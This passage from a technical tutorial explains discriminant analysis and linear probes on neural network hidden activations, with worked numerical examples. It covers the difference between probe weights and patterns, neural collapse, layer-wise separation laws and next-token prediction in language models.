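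Logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe, can produce a different direction from least squares on the same activations. It converts a weighted sum into a probability p of class A and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for A and 0 for B, each activation shifts the weights in proportion to y − p. An activation far on the correct side has p close to y and barely affects the weights, so the points near the boundary mostly determine the direction. Least squares, by contrast, predicts 1.31 for the activation (3, −1), whose target is 1, and counts the excess as an error even though the point is safely in class A.

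When a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, the logistic weights grow without limit unless the analyst penalises them, and their direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. For the eight activations, that direction is (2, −1), which gives class A scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7 and class B scores of −1, −1, −7 and −7. Compared with (5, −4), the separation ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.64, but the gap widens from 0.31 to 0.89 in Euclidean distance. An analyst may prefer (2, −1) for a boundary that tolerates small disturbances, but has more reason to use (5, −4) to describe how whole classes are arranged, because it takes all the points into account.

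### What the criterion misses

A high J does not guarantee that the classes are separable. Suppose 99 activations of class A have a score of 1 and one has a score of −1, while class B has the opposite scores. The separation ratio is 0.96, but no cut classifies every activation correctly. The direction (5, −4) in the eight-point example separates the classes completely with a ratio of only 0.69. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to J as a measure for hidden layers. They argue that J has no upper limit and that a few outliers can change it sharply because it depends on class means.

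Their alternative subtracts every activation in B from every activation in A and looks for a direction along which the differences all have the same sign. Such a direction exists only if a flat boundary separates the classes. For the eight activations, 13 of the 16 differences are positive along unit 1, and all 16 are positive along (5, −4). In their experiments, the measures based on these differences fluctuated less during training than J did. But counting signs ignores the sizes of the differences, so the measure cannot distinguish classes that are barely separated from classes that are far apart.

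A more basic limitation is that S_B reflects only the class means. If the means coincide, every direction has J = 0, as with the English and French inputs, whose values on unit 2 were ±3 and ±1 respectively. *Quadratic discriminant analysis* estimates a separate covariance for each class, so it can use this difference in spread. The terms hᵀΣ⁻¹h no longer cancel, so the boundaries become curved. On unit 2 the English variance is 9 and the French variance is 1, so the two densities are equal at about 1.57 and −1.57. The rule classifies inputs between those values as French and the rest as English, which is correct for all eight inputs. For a layer of 4,000 units, however, the method must estimate about eight million variances and covariances per class.

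Unequal covariances can also make the criterion choose a poor direction when the means differ. Suppose that class A has variance 9 on unit 1 and 1 on unit 2, while class B has the reverse. With classes of equal size, the pooled variance is 5 on both units. The criterion therefore treats both classes as round, though neither is, and returns the direction of the mean difference. Liu and his co-authors list a remedy that keeps the projection linear but replaces the distance between means with the Chernoff distance, which also accounts for differences in covariance.

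Classes are harder to separate when one forms a ring around another, or when each consists of separate clumps. *Kernel discriminant analysis* handles these arrangements by applying Fisher's criterion to new features of the activations, such as squares and products of units. A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two such feature lists without writing them out, so the lists can be very long. The square of unit 2 is enough to separate the English and French inputs, because it equals 9 for every English input and 1 for every French one, which gives a separation ratio of 1.

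Liu and his co-authors note that the choice of kernel strongly affects the result. Kernels also make it harder to study what a network uses. A unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of activations, so it could extract a linear direction in one step, but a kernel may find a distinction that the network would need several more layers to extract, or never extracts. For classes made of clumps, a milder option is local Fisher discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions linear and is implemented in the software package *lfda* (2016). It gives most weight to activations that are close together, so two distant clumps of one class do not count as a single large spread.

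The fourth weakness appears only with three or more classes. S_B adds up squared distances, so one remote class can largely determine the leading direction. Suppose that three equally large classes have a within-class variance of 1 on both units and means at (0, 2), (0, −2) and (30, 0). The between-class variance is 200 on unit 1 and 2.67 on unit 2, so the leading direction is unit 1, with nearly 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues. The first two classes have the same mean on unit 1, although they are four standard deviations apart on unit 2. Keeping both directions loses nothing here, but an analyst who plots only the top two of 37 directions may well miss differences of this kind.

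Pairwise weighting reduces the problem. We can write S_B as a sum over pairs of classes:

S_B = Σ_{g<k} (n_g n_k/n)(m_g − m_k)(m_g − m_k)ᵀ

The analyst then multiplies each pair's term by a weight that falls as the whitened distance between the means grows. Dividing by the squared distance, for instance, reduces the ratio of the example's two eigenvalues from 75:1 to about 2:1. Unit 1 still ranks first, but now only because it separates two pairs of classes while unit 2 mainly separates one. Liu and colleagues caution that such weights do not always improve classification.

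*A Harmonic Mean Linear Discriminant Analysis for Robust Image Classification* proposes a stronger correction. The ordinary criterion in effect maximises the arithmetic mean of the squared distances between classes. The paper maximises their harmonic mean instead, which depends mostly on the smallest distances. On unit 1 the squared distances are 900, 900 and 0, so the arithmetic mean is 600, but the harmonic mean is 0 because one pair of classes coincides. On unit 2 they are 4, 4 and 16, with an arithmetic mean of 8 and a harmonic mean of 5.3, so maximising the harmonic mean selects unit 2 instead of unit 1.

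The limit of G − 1 directions can seem restrictive, especially for two classes in a layer of thousands of units. In 1975, Foley and Sammon proposed a way round it for the two-class case. After finding the first direction, the analyst maximises J again among the directions perpendicular to it, and can repeat this until there are as many directions as units. Liu and his co-authors extend the procedure to any number of classes. They report higher accuracy than with the standard method on a range of benchmark tasks, but note that gains are not guaranteed.

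In the eight-point example, the second direction would be (4, 5), with a separation ratio of 0.15. Under the Gaussian model, it adds no information about the class beyond what the first direction, (5, −4), provides. The class means differ by 20 along (5, −4) and by 16 along (4, 5). Within each class, the score along (4, 5) rises on average by 0.8 for every unit of the score along (5, −4), so the difference in the first score accounts for the whole difference in the second (0.8 × 20 = 16). Extra directions can improve classification only to the extent that the classes depart from Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance, for instance by having different spreads or several clumps.

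## Reading a discriminant plot and its axes

After choosing the directions, the analyst plots each activation by its scores on two of them and marks the points by class. The calculation returns only a list of weights and an eigenvalue for each direction, so the analyst must then try to work out what each axis represents. Two studies from the early 1990s show how much an analyst can learn from such plots and how easily they can mislead.

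### From a scatter plot to a state machine

In *Operators and curried functions*, Wiles and Bloesch trained a small recurrent network with three input units, five hidden units and one output unit. A recurrent network receives its previous hidden activation along with each new input, so it can carry information forward in time. One input pattern specified a logical function (AND, OR or XOR), and a string of 0s and 1s followed. At each step the network had to apply the current function to the new digit and its previous output. AND gives 1 if both are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. During training the output layer also had five "hint" units, whose targets carried information about the current function and so forced the hidden layer to retain it. The trained network made no mistakes, even on strings of 50 digits. Of five networks trained from different starting weights,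 three learned their training set perfectly and the other two came within 1% of perfect.

The network needs to store only the current function and its last output to answer correctly, which makes six possible states. Wiles and Bloesch used these states as the classes for CDA and computed the first three canonical components. A plot of components 1 and 2 showed three tight clusters, one per function. A plot of components 1 and 3 showed six regions, with the functions separated horizontally and the outputs vertically.

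They then drew an arrow from each activation to the next, making a separate plot for each of the five possible inputs. The arrows for the two digits led from region to region as follows. A, R and X stand for AND, OR and XOR, and the number is the last output.

| Region before the input | Region after a 0 | Region after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A0 | A1 |
| A0 | A0 | A0 |
| R1 | R1 | R1 |
| R0 | R0 | R1 |
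| X1 | X1 | X0 |
| X0 | X0 | X1 |

The function inputs worked differently. AND sent the network to A1, OR to R0 and XOR to X0, wherever it was before. These are sensible places to start because in each of them the output copies the next digit. The three regions therefore give the same output after one digit, but can give different outputs after two. For example, if the first digit is 0, the network keeps outputting 0 under AND until a new function arrives, while under OR it can still output 1.

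With the arrows, the plot describes a complete finite state machine, a set of states with a rule for moving between them. Each region can also be read as a function of the next digit. X1 inverts the digit, while A0 gives the same result whatever the digit is. This is the "curried function" of the title, a function of many arguments that becomes a simpler one each time an argument is filled in.

The table follows from the labels, since any network that answers correctly must go from A1 to A0 when it receives a 0. Beyond this, the plot shows that the arrows into a state all land in one compact region, so activations with different histories end up close together. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CDA favours directions with little spread inside the classes, and traces of the history could survive in the two dimensions that the first three components leave out. As a more convincing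 check, Wiles and Bloesch also ran a cluster analysis, which uses no labels, and applied CDA to the resulting clusters. The results were similar, so the grouping did not come from the labels alone.

### One hidden layer, two projections

Six states are few enough for each to have its own region, but Wiles and Ollila chose a task with many more combinations. A scene had two locations, each either empty or holding an object with one of three shapes and one of three colours, which makes (3 × 3 + 1)² = 100 scenes. Each location had three input units for shape and three for colour, and the network had to reproduce all 12 values at its output through 20 hidden units.

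They first grouped the hidden activations by colour, which gives ten possible groups: one for no object, three for a single object and six for pairs. The plot showed ten clusters arranged in overlapping regions. One region contained all scenes with a red object, another contained all scenes with a blue object, and their overlap contained the scenes with one of each. They then grouped the same activations by shape, and CDA returned a different plane with a similar arrangement for triangles, circles and squares. A scene with a red triangle and a blue circle is in the red–blue overlap of the first plot and the triangle–circle overlap of the second.

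A few overlapping regions can represent many combinations. If the scenes also had one of two background colours, a state machine would need twice as many states, but the hidden layer would need only two more regions, divided along a direction it was not yet using.

Wiles and Ollila were surprised that the scenes separated by number of objects. They suggested that the network's 20 hidden units leave spare dimensions, where it can keep variation the task does not require. If so, a smaller network should lose that variation, and in a second network with only 8 hidden units, the scenes did not separate by number.

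However, the number of objects follows from the colour targets. Each object turns on exactly one of the six targets, so the number of objects is their sum. Each output unit responds to a weighted sum of the hidden activations. Adding the six sums gives another weighted sum, which defines a direction in activation space. If each sum is about +a when its unit should be on and −a when it should be off, the total is −6a for an empty scene, −4a for one object and −2a for two. Learning the colour task therefore produces a direction that separates scenes by number with little or no further learning, provided that the sums are of similar size.

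The smaller network may have failed to meet that condition. The 12 targets vary in ten dimensions, because at each location the number of shapes must equal the number of colours. Twenty hidden units can represent all ten. With eight units, the 12 weighted sums vary in at most eight dimensions, so they cannot all stay at +a and −a. Their sizes must change from scene to scene, which can blur the total. If so, the small network had too few units for the features it needed, and the large one stored nothing superfluous. The experiment does not show which account is right, because it compares only one network of each size and the paper does not report how accurately the smaller one reproduced its scenes.

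A better test would use a property that is not a sum of targets, such as whether two objects have the same colour. The average of the targets is the same over all same-coloured pairs as over all mixed pairs, so a hidden layer that only copied the targets would give a separation ratio of 0. If large networks separated these two classes and small ones did not, the case for spare dimensions would be much stronger.

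### What two plotted dimensions can hide

A plot of the same scenes can also hide a difference that is present in the discriminant subspace. Suppose the hidden layer holds an exact copy of the targets, plus a little noise that is equal in every direction. The class means of the ten colour groups then depend only on the numbers of red, green and blue objects, so they occupy three dimensions. Across the 100 scenes, the between-class variance is 0.06 along the direction of the total number of objects, in which all three counts rise together, and 0.30 along every direction perpendicular to it. The first two components therefore span the plane perpendicular to the total number of objects, which is the third component, with about 9% of the sum of the eigenvalues. The table gives the groups' positions in the plotted plane, along two rescaled axes.

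| Colours in the scene | Number of scenes | Red − green | Red + green − 2 × blue | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| green | 6 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue | 6 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| red, red | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| green, green | 9 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| blue, blue | 9 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| red, green | 18 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| red, blue | 18 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| green, blue | 18 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

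Each of the ten groups has its own position in the plot, but the one-object and two-object scenes have the same average, (0, 0), and the two-object scenes surround the others, so no straight line separates them. The third component separates the three numbers of objects perfectly, but an analyst with only this plot might conclude that the layer has no direction for the number of objects. The recurrent network is a real example of this problem. The plot of its components 1 and 2 put both outputs of a function in one cluster, and component 3 separated them.

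Two classes separated by a gap in a discriminant plot are also separated in the full space, at least for the points plotted, though a random grouping can produce gaps too. But classes that overlap in the plot may separate when another component is added. Before reporting that two classes overlap, the analyst should therefore measure the distance between their means on all the components, or count how many activations are closest to the mean of their own class.

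### How to name an axis

Both of the scene plots had a "first canonical component", but these were different directions in the same 20-dimensional space. One separated colours and the other separated shapes because the analysts used those properties as labels. Neither plot shows that its first component is the main dimension of the layer. The name of an axis describes a contrast between the groups in the analysis, and a property that nobody used as a label will not get its own axis, however prominent it is in the activations.

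An analyst can find the contrast along an axis by listing the class means in order. In the recurrent network, component 3 had output 0 on one side and output 1 on the other within every function, so "output" is a fair name for it. Three functions can differ in two dimensions, and component 2 also helped to separate them, so "function" describes the plane of components 1 and 2 better than it describes component 1 alone.

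This matters more when eigenvalues are tied. In the calculation for the scenes, every direction in the plane has the same between-class variance of 0.30, so the axis "red minus green" is no better than "blue minus the average of red and green" or any mixture of the two. A slightly different sample of activations could rotate the axes within the plane, so only the plane is stable enough to name. The sign of an axis is always arbitrary, because w and −w give the same ratio.

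Distances on a CDA plot measure separation relative to the spread inside the classes, so two clusters can be far apart on the plot because they are far apart in activation space or because both are narrow in that direction. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two simulated neurons and three stimuli. The discriminant axis spaces the three stimuli equally, even though the responses to stimuli 1 and 2 are close together and far from those to stimulus 3.

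### Weights are not patterns

The largest weights are an unreliable basis for naming an axis, because a unit can have a large weight even when its average is the same in every class. In the example of eight activations in two classes, the discriminant direction is (5, −4). Unit 2 has a large negative weight only because it cancels variation that unit 2 shares with unit 1 inside each class. Unit 2's average is 0 in both classes, so the weight does not mean that it is lower in class A.

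Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this mistake in brain research, where a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights might cut in the wrong place. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second sensor's reading from the first's. The two sensors then have equally large weights, although only the first picks up the signal.

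The irrelevant sensor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The discriminant direction is proportional to (1, 2). In their simulated data, sensor 2 has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, but adding it to sensor 1 raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

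Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter*, because they extract a score from the data. They contrast it with the *pattern*, which gives the amount by which each measurement changes when the score changes. To get from one to the other, measure the activations h from their overall mean, let z = wᵀh be the score, and write

h = az + e

where a is the pattern and the remainder e is uncorrelated with z. Multiplying both sides by z and averaging removes e. The average of hz is Cw, where C is the total covariance of the activations, so

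a = Cw / variance of z

For the discriminant direction w, using S_W in place of C gives a pattern with the same direction. In the example, S_W w = (72, 0) and S_T w = (232, 0). Both are zero on unit 2 and parallel to the difference between the class means, (4, 0). With two classes, the pattern is always parallel to this difference, because w is proportional to S_W⁻¹(m₁ − m₂) and multiplying by S_W undoes the inverse. With more classes, the eigenvalue equation gives S_W w = S_B w/λ, so each pattern is a combination of the offsets of the class means from the overall mean.

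As Haufe and colleagues point out, an analyst who only wants to know which units differ on average between two classes therefore gains nothing from discriminant analysis, since comparing the means one unit at a time gives the same answer. Discriminant analysis is useful for finding which weighted sum of activations best recovers the class, and how well it does so.

They also tested how well filters and patterns recover a known signal, using 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Penalties on the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type, but the weights were still large in a corner of the sensor grid that the signal never reached. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96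 and 0.99. The patterns also varied much less between datasets than the filters did, because filters depend on the noise as well as the signal. A penalty that sets most weights to zero may thus produce a short list of units, but it does not ensure that the class shows up in those units.

Shrinkage, the usual remedy when S_W has no inverse, also changes the pattern that the conversion produces. In the eight-point example, very strong shrinkage turns the direction into the mean difference, (4, 0). Multiplying this direction by S_T gives (288, 128), so unit 2 reappears in the pattern although its class means are equal. This happens because the formula describes what varies with the score, and unit 2 varies with unit 1 even when the score uses only unit 1. Subtracting one class mean from the other to get the pattern avoids this problem, but it still cannot separate the class from something that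 regularly accompanies it, such as input length.

### Separate axes for reading and reconstruction

Some methods compute both sets of numbers at once. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, studied neurons in monkeys and rats whose activity depended on several things together, such as the stimulus, the animal's decision and the time. Their method splits the recordings into averages for each of these factors, as the analysis of variance does. For each factor, it then looks for a decoder D and an encoder F that minimise

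‖X_s − FDX‖²

where X holds the recordings and X_s is a copy in which the average for its stimulus (or other factor) replaces each recording. The decoder compresses the activity into a few scores, and the encoder reconstructs the averages from those scores. Ordinary PCA uses the same axes for both jobs.

The method gives a decoder proportional to (5, −4) and an encoder of (1, 0) for the eight activations when class is the only factor. These match the earlier filter and pattern. The match is not always exact, but Kobak and colleagues say that their decoding axes roughly correspond to discriminant axes, and their encoding axes to the directions in which a factor causes the most variation. They argue that an analyst needs both, because a decoder is a weighted sum that a brain could plausibly compute from its neurons, but the analyst can't reconstruct the data or measure how much of its variance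 a component explains without the encoder.

Kobak and colleagues mainly criticise discriminant analysis for handling one label at a time, as in the separate plots for colour and shape. In one experiment, monkeys compared two vibrations on a fingertip while researchers recorded from 832 neurons. To find the axes for the first vibration with discriminant analysis, Kobak and colleagues had to treat every combination of six frequencies and 501 time points as a class, which made 3,006 classes with two data points each. With carefully tuned shrinkage, the components were still similar to those from their own method, demixed PCA. On average, a single factor accounted for 97% of the variance in each of the first 15 demixed components, compared with 76% for ordinary principal components and 55% for individual neurons.

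The gap between weights and patterns is wider still in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 linear probes on two models with seven to eight billion parameters, covering 25 tasks and three layers. It compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, compared with 0.78 for the eight activations. Between the pattern and the difference of class means, it was 0.99 in both models. This is largely expected, since the two are identical by algebra for a least-squares probe without a penalty. The low cosines are more informative because the algebra doesn't require the weights to be so far from the pattern. The paper also reports that the weights changed with the questions used to train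 the probe, while the difference of means was stable for each task and layer.

Which of the two to report depends on the question, and the choice also matters when researchers edit activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) favours the difference of means for specifying a concept, because it gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The paper models each activation as a sum of the intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise, and assumes that the unwanted concept varies independently of the other two in the data. This assumption holds when the examples are balanced for the unwanted concept, but often fails when activations are grouped by the network's answer.

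## What training does to variation within and between classes

Discriminant analysis searches fixed hidden activations for directions that separate the classes, whereas training changes the activations until the output layer can distinguish the classes. Because the output layer computes only weighted sums of the last hidden layer, one might expect training to move the class means apart and reduce the variation within each class, which would give a high separation ratio.

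### Why low error requires separation

Webb and Lowe (1990) proved a version of this in *The optimised internal representation of multilayer classifier networks performs nonlinear discriminant analysis*. Their network has linear outputs, meaning that no curve is applied to the final weighted sums, and training minimises the squared error. For a hidden activation h_i, the output is Uh_i + b, where U holds the output weights and b the constants. The target t_i has one entry per class. The error is

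E = Σ_i ‖t_i − Uh_i − b‖²

The best b makes the average output equal to the average target t̄. What remains is a least-squares regression of t_i − t̄ on h_i − m, with the solution

U = KS_T⁺, where K = Σ_i (t_i − t̄)(h_i − m)ᵀ

S_T⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of S_T. It acts as an inverse in the directions where the activations vary and gives zero in the others. Substituting U back into the error gives

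E_min = Σ_i ‖t_i − t̄‖² − tr(KᵀK S_T⁺)

The first term depends only on the targets, so the hidden layer affects the error only through the trace. Suppose that the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The offsets h_i − m sum to zero, so t̄ drops out of K, and the row of K for class g is n_g(m_g − m)ᵀ. Then

KᵀK = Σ_g n_g² (m_g − m)(m_g − m)ᵀ

This is S_B except that n_g is squared. If all G classes have the same size, KᵀK is n/G times S_B, and the error becomes

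E_min = (n/G) [(G − 1) − tr(S_B S_T⁺)]

The trace is the sum of the separation ratios along the discriminant directions. There are at most G − 1 such directions, and no ratio exceeds 1, so the bracket is the total amount by which the ratios fall short of 1. For the eight activations with discriminant direction (5, −4), the only ratio is 0.69 and the error is 4 × (1 − 0.69) = 1.24. Once the output weights are optimal, training can lower the error further only by changing the activations to raise the trace.

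Because each ratio is bounded, a direction that already separates its classes well can add little more. Raising λ from 1 to 3 raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75, but raising it from 49 to 99 adds only 0.01. Separating classes that still overlap therefore reduces squared error more than pushing a remote class further away.

When classes differ in size, the squared n_g gives large classes extra weight. At the same distance from the overall mean, a class of 1,000 counts 100 times as much as a class of 100, rather than 10 times as in the usual S_B. Setting the target for class g to 1/√n_g instead of 1 restores the usual S_B. Alternatively, weighting each example's error by 1/n_g makes all classes count equally in both S_B and S_T.

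Gallinari and colleagues (1991) studied the same connection in *On the relations between discriminant analysis and multilayer perceptrons*, including the case where the hidden units are linear too. A layer of k linear units can only project the input onto k directions, so tr(S_B S_T⁺) becomes the trace criterion for choosing those directions, with S_T in place of S_W. For classes of equal size, the best such layer spans the top k discriminant directions of the input. Nonlinear hidden units are not limited to projections, which is why Webb and Lowe's title includes the word "nonlinear".

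The theorem describes the lowest possible error, which training may not reach. A trace of G − 1 requires the within-class scatter S_W to be zero only along G − 1 directions, and in a wide layer this can happen without any learning. With 160 activations in 300 dimensions, the output weights can normally fit any labels exactly, so even an untrained hidden layer reaches the maximum trace.

### Neural collapse

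Thirty years later, large image classifiers turned out to go further than the theorem requires. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed networks past the point where they classified every training image correctly. Training can continue beyond that point because the usual loss, *cross-entropy*, penalises any probability below 1 for the correct class. In this late phase, they observed four changes in the last hidden layer, which they named *neural collapse*:

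- The activations of each class converge to their class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal and maximal angles between them. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. The cosine between any two offsets from the overall mean is −1/(G − 1), so −1/9 for ten classes.
- The output weights for each class become proportional to the offset of that class's mean.
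- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

(Neural collapse has nothing to do with *model collapse*, the decline of generative models trained on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out.)

The experiments covered three network designs and seven image datasets, with the same number of training images in every class. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models in all, most of them for 350 passes through the data, and chose the learning rate with the best final test error for each combination. To track the first change they used

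tr(S_W S_B⁺) / G

The pseudo-inverse divides the within-class scatter along each principal direction of the class means by the between-class scatter in that direction. The measure fell during training for every combination and kept falling after training error reached zero. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree and that signs of it appear before the late phase of training begins.

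The measure differs slightly from the one that discriminant analysis would suggest. In the eight-point example, S_B is 32 on unit 1 and 0 on unit 2, so the trace is 40/32 = 1.25 and the scatter on unit 2 does not count. This trace equals 1/J along the mean difference, whereas 1/J along the discriminant direction is only 0.45. A layer can therefore have a poor value even though a flat boundary separates its classes perfectly. A value near zero means that within-class variation has vanished from the space of the class means, but the measure does not include variation at right angles to that space.

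Papyan and colleagues also reported that test accuracy usually rose during the late phase, by a median of about 0.35 percentage points. It fell in three of the 21 combinations, including two of the three on ImageNet, the hardest dataset. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that an image classifier's activations could collapse on its training images without collapsing on test images, and described several settings in which more collapse in training accompanied worse test performance. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, also argue that too much separation can lead to overfitting. To learn how a layer represents new inputs, an analyst therefore needs scatter matrices computed from inputs that the network did not see in training.

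### How collapse affects the choice of direction

Papyan and colleagues show that, under complete collapse, the output weights follow from Webb and Lowe's formula. With S_W = 0, S_T equals S_B. Because the class means have equal distances and angles, their scatter has the same value, s, in every direction they span, so multiplying a vector in that space by S_B⁺ divides it by s. The formula U = KS_T⁺ then gives each class output weights proportional to m_g − m. Subtracting the weights for class B from those for class A leaves a multiple of m_A − m_B. Papyan and colleagues prove the same alignment for cross-entropy, using an earlier result that the weights approach the boundary with the widest gap. If every activation sits on its class mean, the widest gap between two classes runs along the line joining their means.

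The formula for the discriminant direction, S_W⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), is undefined when S_W = 0, because S_W then has no inverse. In practice some scatter always remains, and the direction depends on the shape of that scatter, however small it is. Suppose training shrinks every offset from the class mean in the eight-point example to a hundredth of its size, while the means stay at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The entries 40 and 32 in S_W then become 0.004 and 0.0032.

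| Rule | Direction before collapse | Angle to mean difference | Direction after collapse | Angle to mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_W⁻¹(m₁ − m₂) | (5, −4) | 39° | (5, −4) | 39° |
| The same, with 0.1 added to the diagonal of S_W | (40.1, −32) | 39° | (0.104, −0.0032) | 2° |
| Widest gap | (2, −1) | 27° | (3.94, −0.06) | 1° |

Dividing S_W by 10,000 does not change the unregularised discriminant direction, but it moves the other two rules almost all the way to the mean difference. Adding a constant to the diagonal has this effect because the constant is small compared with 40 but much larger than 0.004. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that Papyan and colleagues used throughout, modifies least squares in the same way, which helps to explain why a network's output weights follow the means.

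After the collapse, (5, −4) and (1, 0) both have separation ratios above 0.999, so either direction separates the classes well. They differ only because of the tiny variation left within the classes, which may reflect a few unusual inputs or rounding error. A different sample of inputs could turn (5, −4) into (5, 4). Shrinkage or the mean difference is therefore safer for a collapsed layer. With more than two classes, every direction in the discriminant subspace also has a separation ratio close to 1, so the individual axes are nearly tied.

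### Separation from layer to layer

Webb and Lowe's theorem applies only to the layer that feeds the outputs. An earlier layer can have a separation ratio of zero in every direction and still hold all the information the next layer needs to separate the classes. In an earlier example, unit 2 had values of ±3 for English inputs and ±1 for French inputs, with a mean of 0 for both languages. The next layer could contain two *rectifiers*, units that pass positive sums and replace negative ones with 0, where one takes unit 2's value as input and the other takes its negative. Their outputs would add up to 3 for every English input and 1 for every French one, raising the best separation ratio from 0 to 1 in a single layer.

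Zarka and colleagues proved in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* that rectifiers can separate class means in this way and raise Fisher's ratio. They also proved that *soft-thresholding*, which moves each value toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, can reduce the variation within classes while preserving the means. An image classifier built from these two operations matched the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, with fewer layers.

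How much each layer of an ordinary network contributes is a matter for measurement. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, computed D = tr(S_W S_B⁺) after every layer, starting with the raw image as layer 0. They call D the separation fuzziness. In trained networks it fell by a roughly constant factor ρ per layer:

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

The experiments used three training methods on networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, as the data. The logarithm of D fell almost linearly with depth, with correlations between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, meaning each layer multiplied D by about that amount. At that rate D halves about every three and a half layers and should be about 2% of its starting value after 19 layers.

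The pattern comes from training, since D may rise with depth in an untrained network. The lower layers improve first, and the upper layers catch up later. In a 20-layer network trained for 600 passes through the data, the straight line began to appear around pass 100, before neural collapse. It also appeared on other image datasets and with unbalanced classes. In residual networks, where shortcuts carry activations past groups of layers, the pattern held from group to group but not from layer to layer.

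More layers did not always bring more separation. The 20-layer networks finished with higher D than the 8-layer ones, and the best depth was 6 for handwritten digits, 10 for clothing and 12 for small colour photographs. He and Su argue that equal steps make the total reduction least sensitive to small changes in the weights if the disturbance is the same size at every layer. They also compared two networks with about the same training loss, and the one that followed the law had higher test accuracy, 23.9% against 19.7%. This comparison covers only one pair of weak classifiers, and He and Su acknowledge that some networks with good test performance do not follow the law.

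The law did not appear without *batch normalisation*, a step that rescales each unit's values across a batch of inputs. The *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* describes equal progress across layers as one of several regimes. Depending on the noise in training and the strength of the nonlinearity, the layers may make equal progress, or the shallow or deep layers may make more.

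D can fall from one layer to the next without the classes becoming easier to separate. He and Su say that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged, but they can still change it. In the eight-point example, if a linear layer replaces unit 1 with 5 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2 and keeps unit 2, D drops from 1.25 to 0.45. The next layer could have computed the same combination from the original units, so no class information has become more accessible to it, and the best separation ratio stays at 0.69. tr(S_B S_T⁺) is better for comparing layers in this respect because no invertible linear transformation changes it, though it requires many more inputs than units.

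### Next-token prediction

Language models also classify, since at each position they choose the next token from a vocabulary. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse that this task violates. The classes far outnumber the dimensions of the hidden layer, but equal and maximal angles require at most one more class than dimensions. Some tokens are far more common than others. The same context can precede different tokens. Most language models make only a few passes through their training data, so they never come near zero error.

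Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. The vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, and the last hidden layer had between 64 and 1,024 units. They grouped its activations by the token that actually came next. For each pair of classes c and c′ with a distance d between their means, they measured

(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2d² · d²)

where σ_c² is the average squared distance of an activation from its class mean. This quantity fell sharply as models grew, more with width than with depth, and fell further with longer training. The class means also spread more evenly in all directions. The network's answer agreed more often with the nearest class mean. But the output weights did not come to align with the class means, so one part of neural collapse was missing.

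The size of the fall is hard to interpret because of the second d² in the formula, which Wu and Papyan added to give more weight to easily confused pairs. This factor makes the measure depend on the scale of the activations, so doubling them all divides it by four. Wu and Papyan report that the class means moved further from their centre in wider and longer-trained models, so larger activations may account for some of the apparent collapse.

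They also trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Even among these, copies with less within-class variation tended to predict better, but the correlation was weak (R² = 0.19, p = 0.0485) and would not be significant after correcting for the seven properties tested. The correlation for agreement with the nearest mean was much stronger (R² = 0.49, p = 0.0001).

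Ambiguous contexts limit collapse, however long the model trains. More than half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of those cases. The same activation therefore belongs to several classes, and the within-class scatter can vanish only if those classes have the same mean. Labelling activations by the model's own most probable token avoids this overlap, but activations within a class must still vary if the model's confidence does. The model computes its probabilities from the last hidden activation, so it cannot give a comma 75% in one context and 99% in another if both contexts have the same activation.

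Separation from layer to layer also looks different in language models. He and Su found that their law does not seem to hold for BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and suggested that this is because its layers build features of tokens while the labels concern whole sentences. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He, 2024) instead measured how well each layer's activations predict the next token. In a range of open models, including some that are not transformers, every layer improved the prediction by about the same factor. This regularity does not by itself show that the activations of each class gather around their mean.

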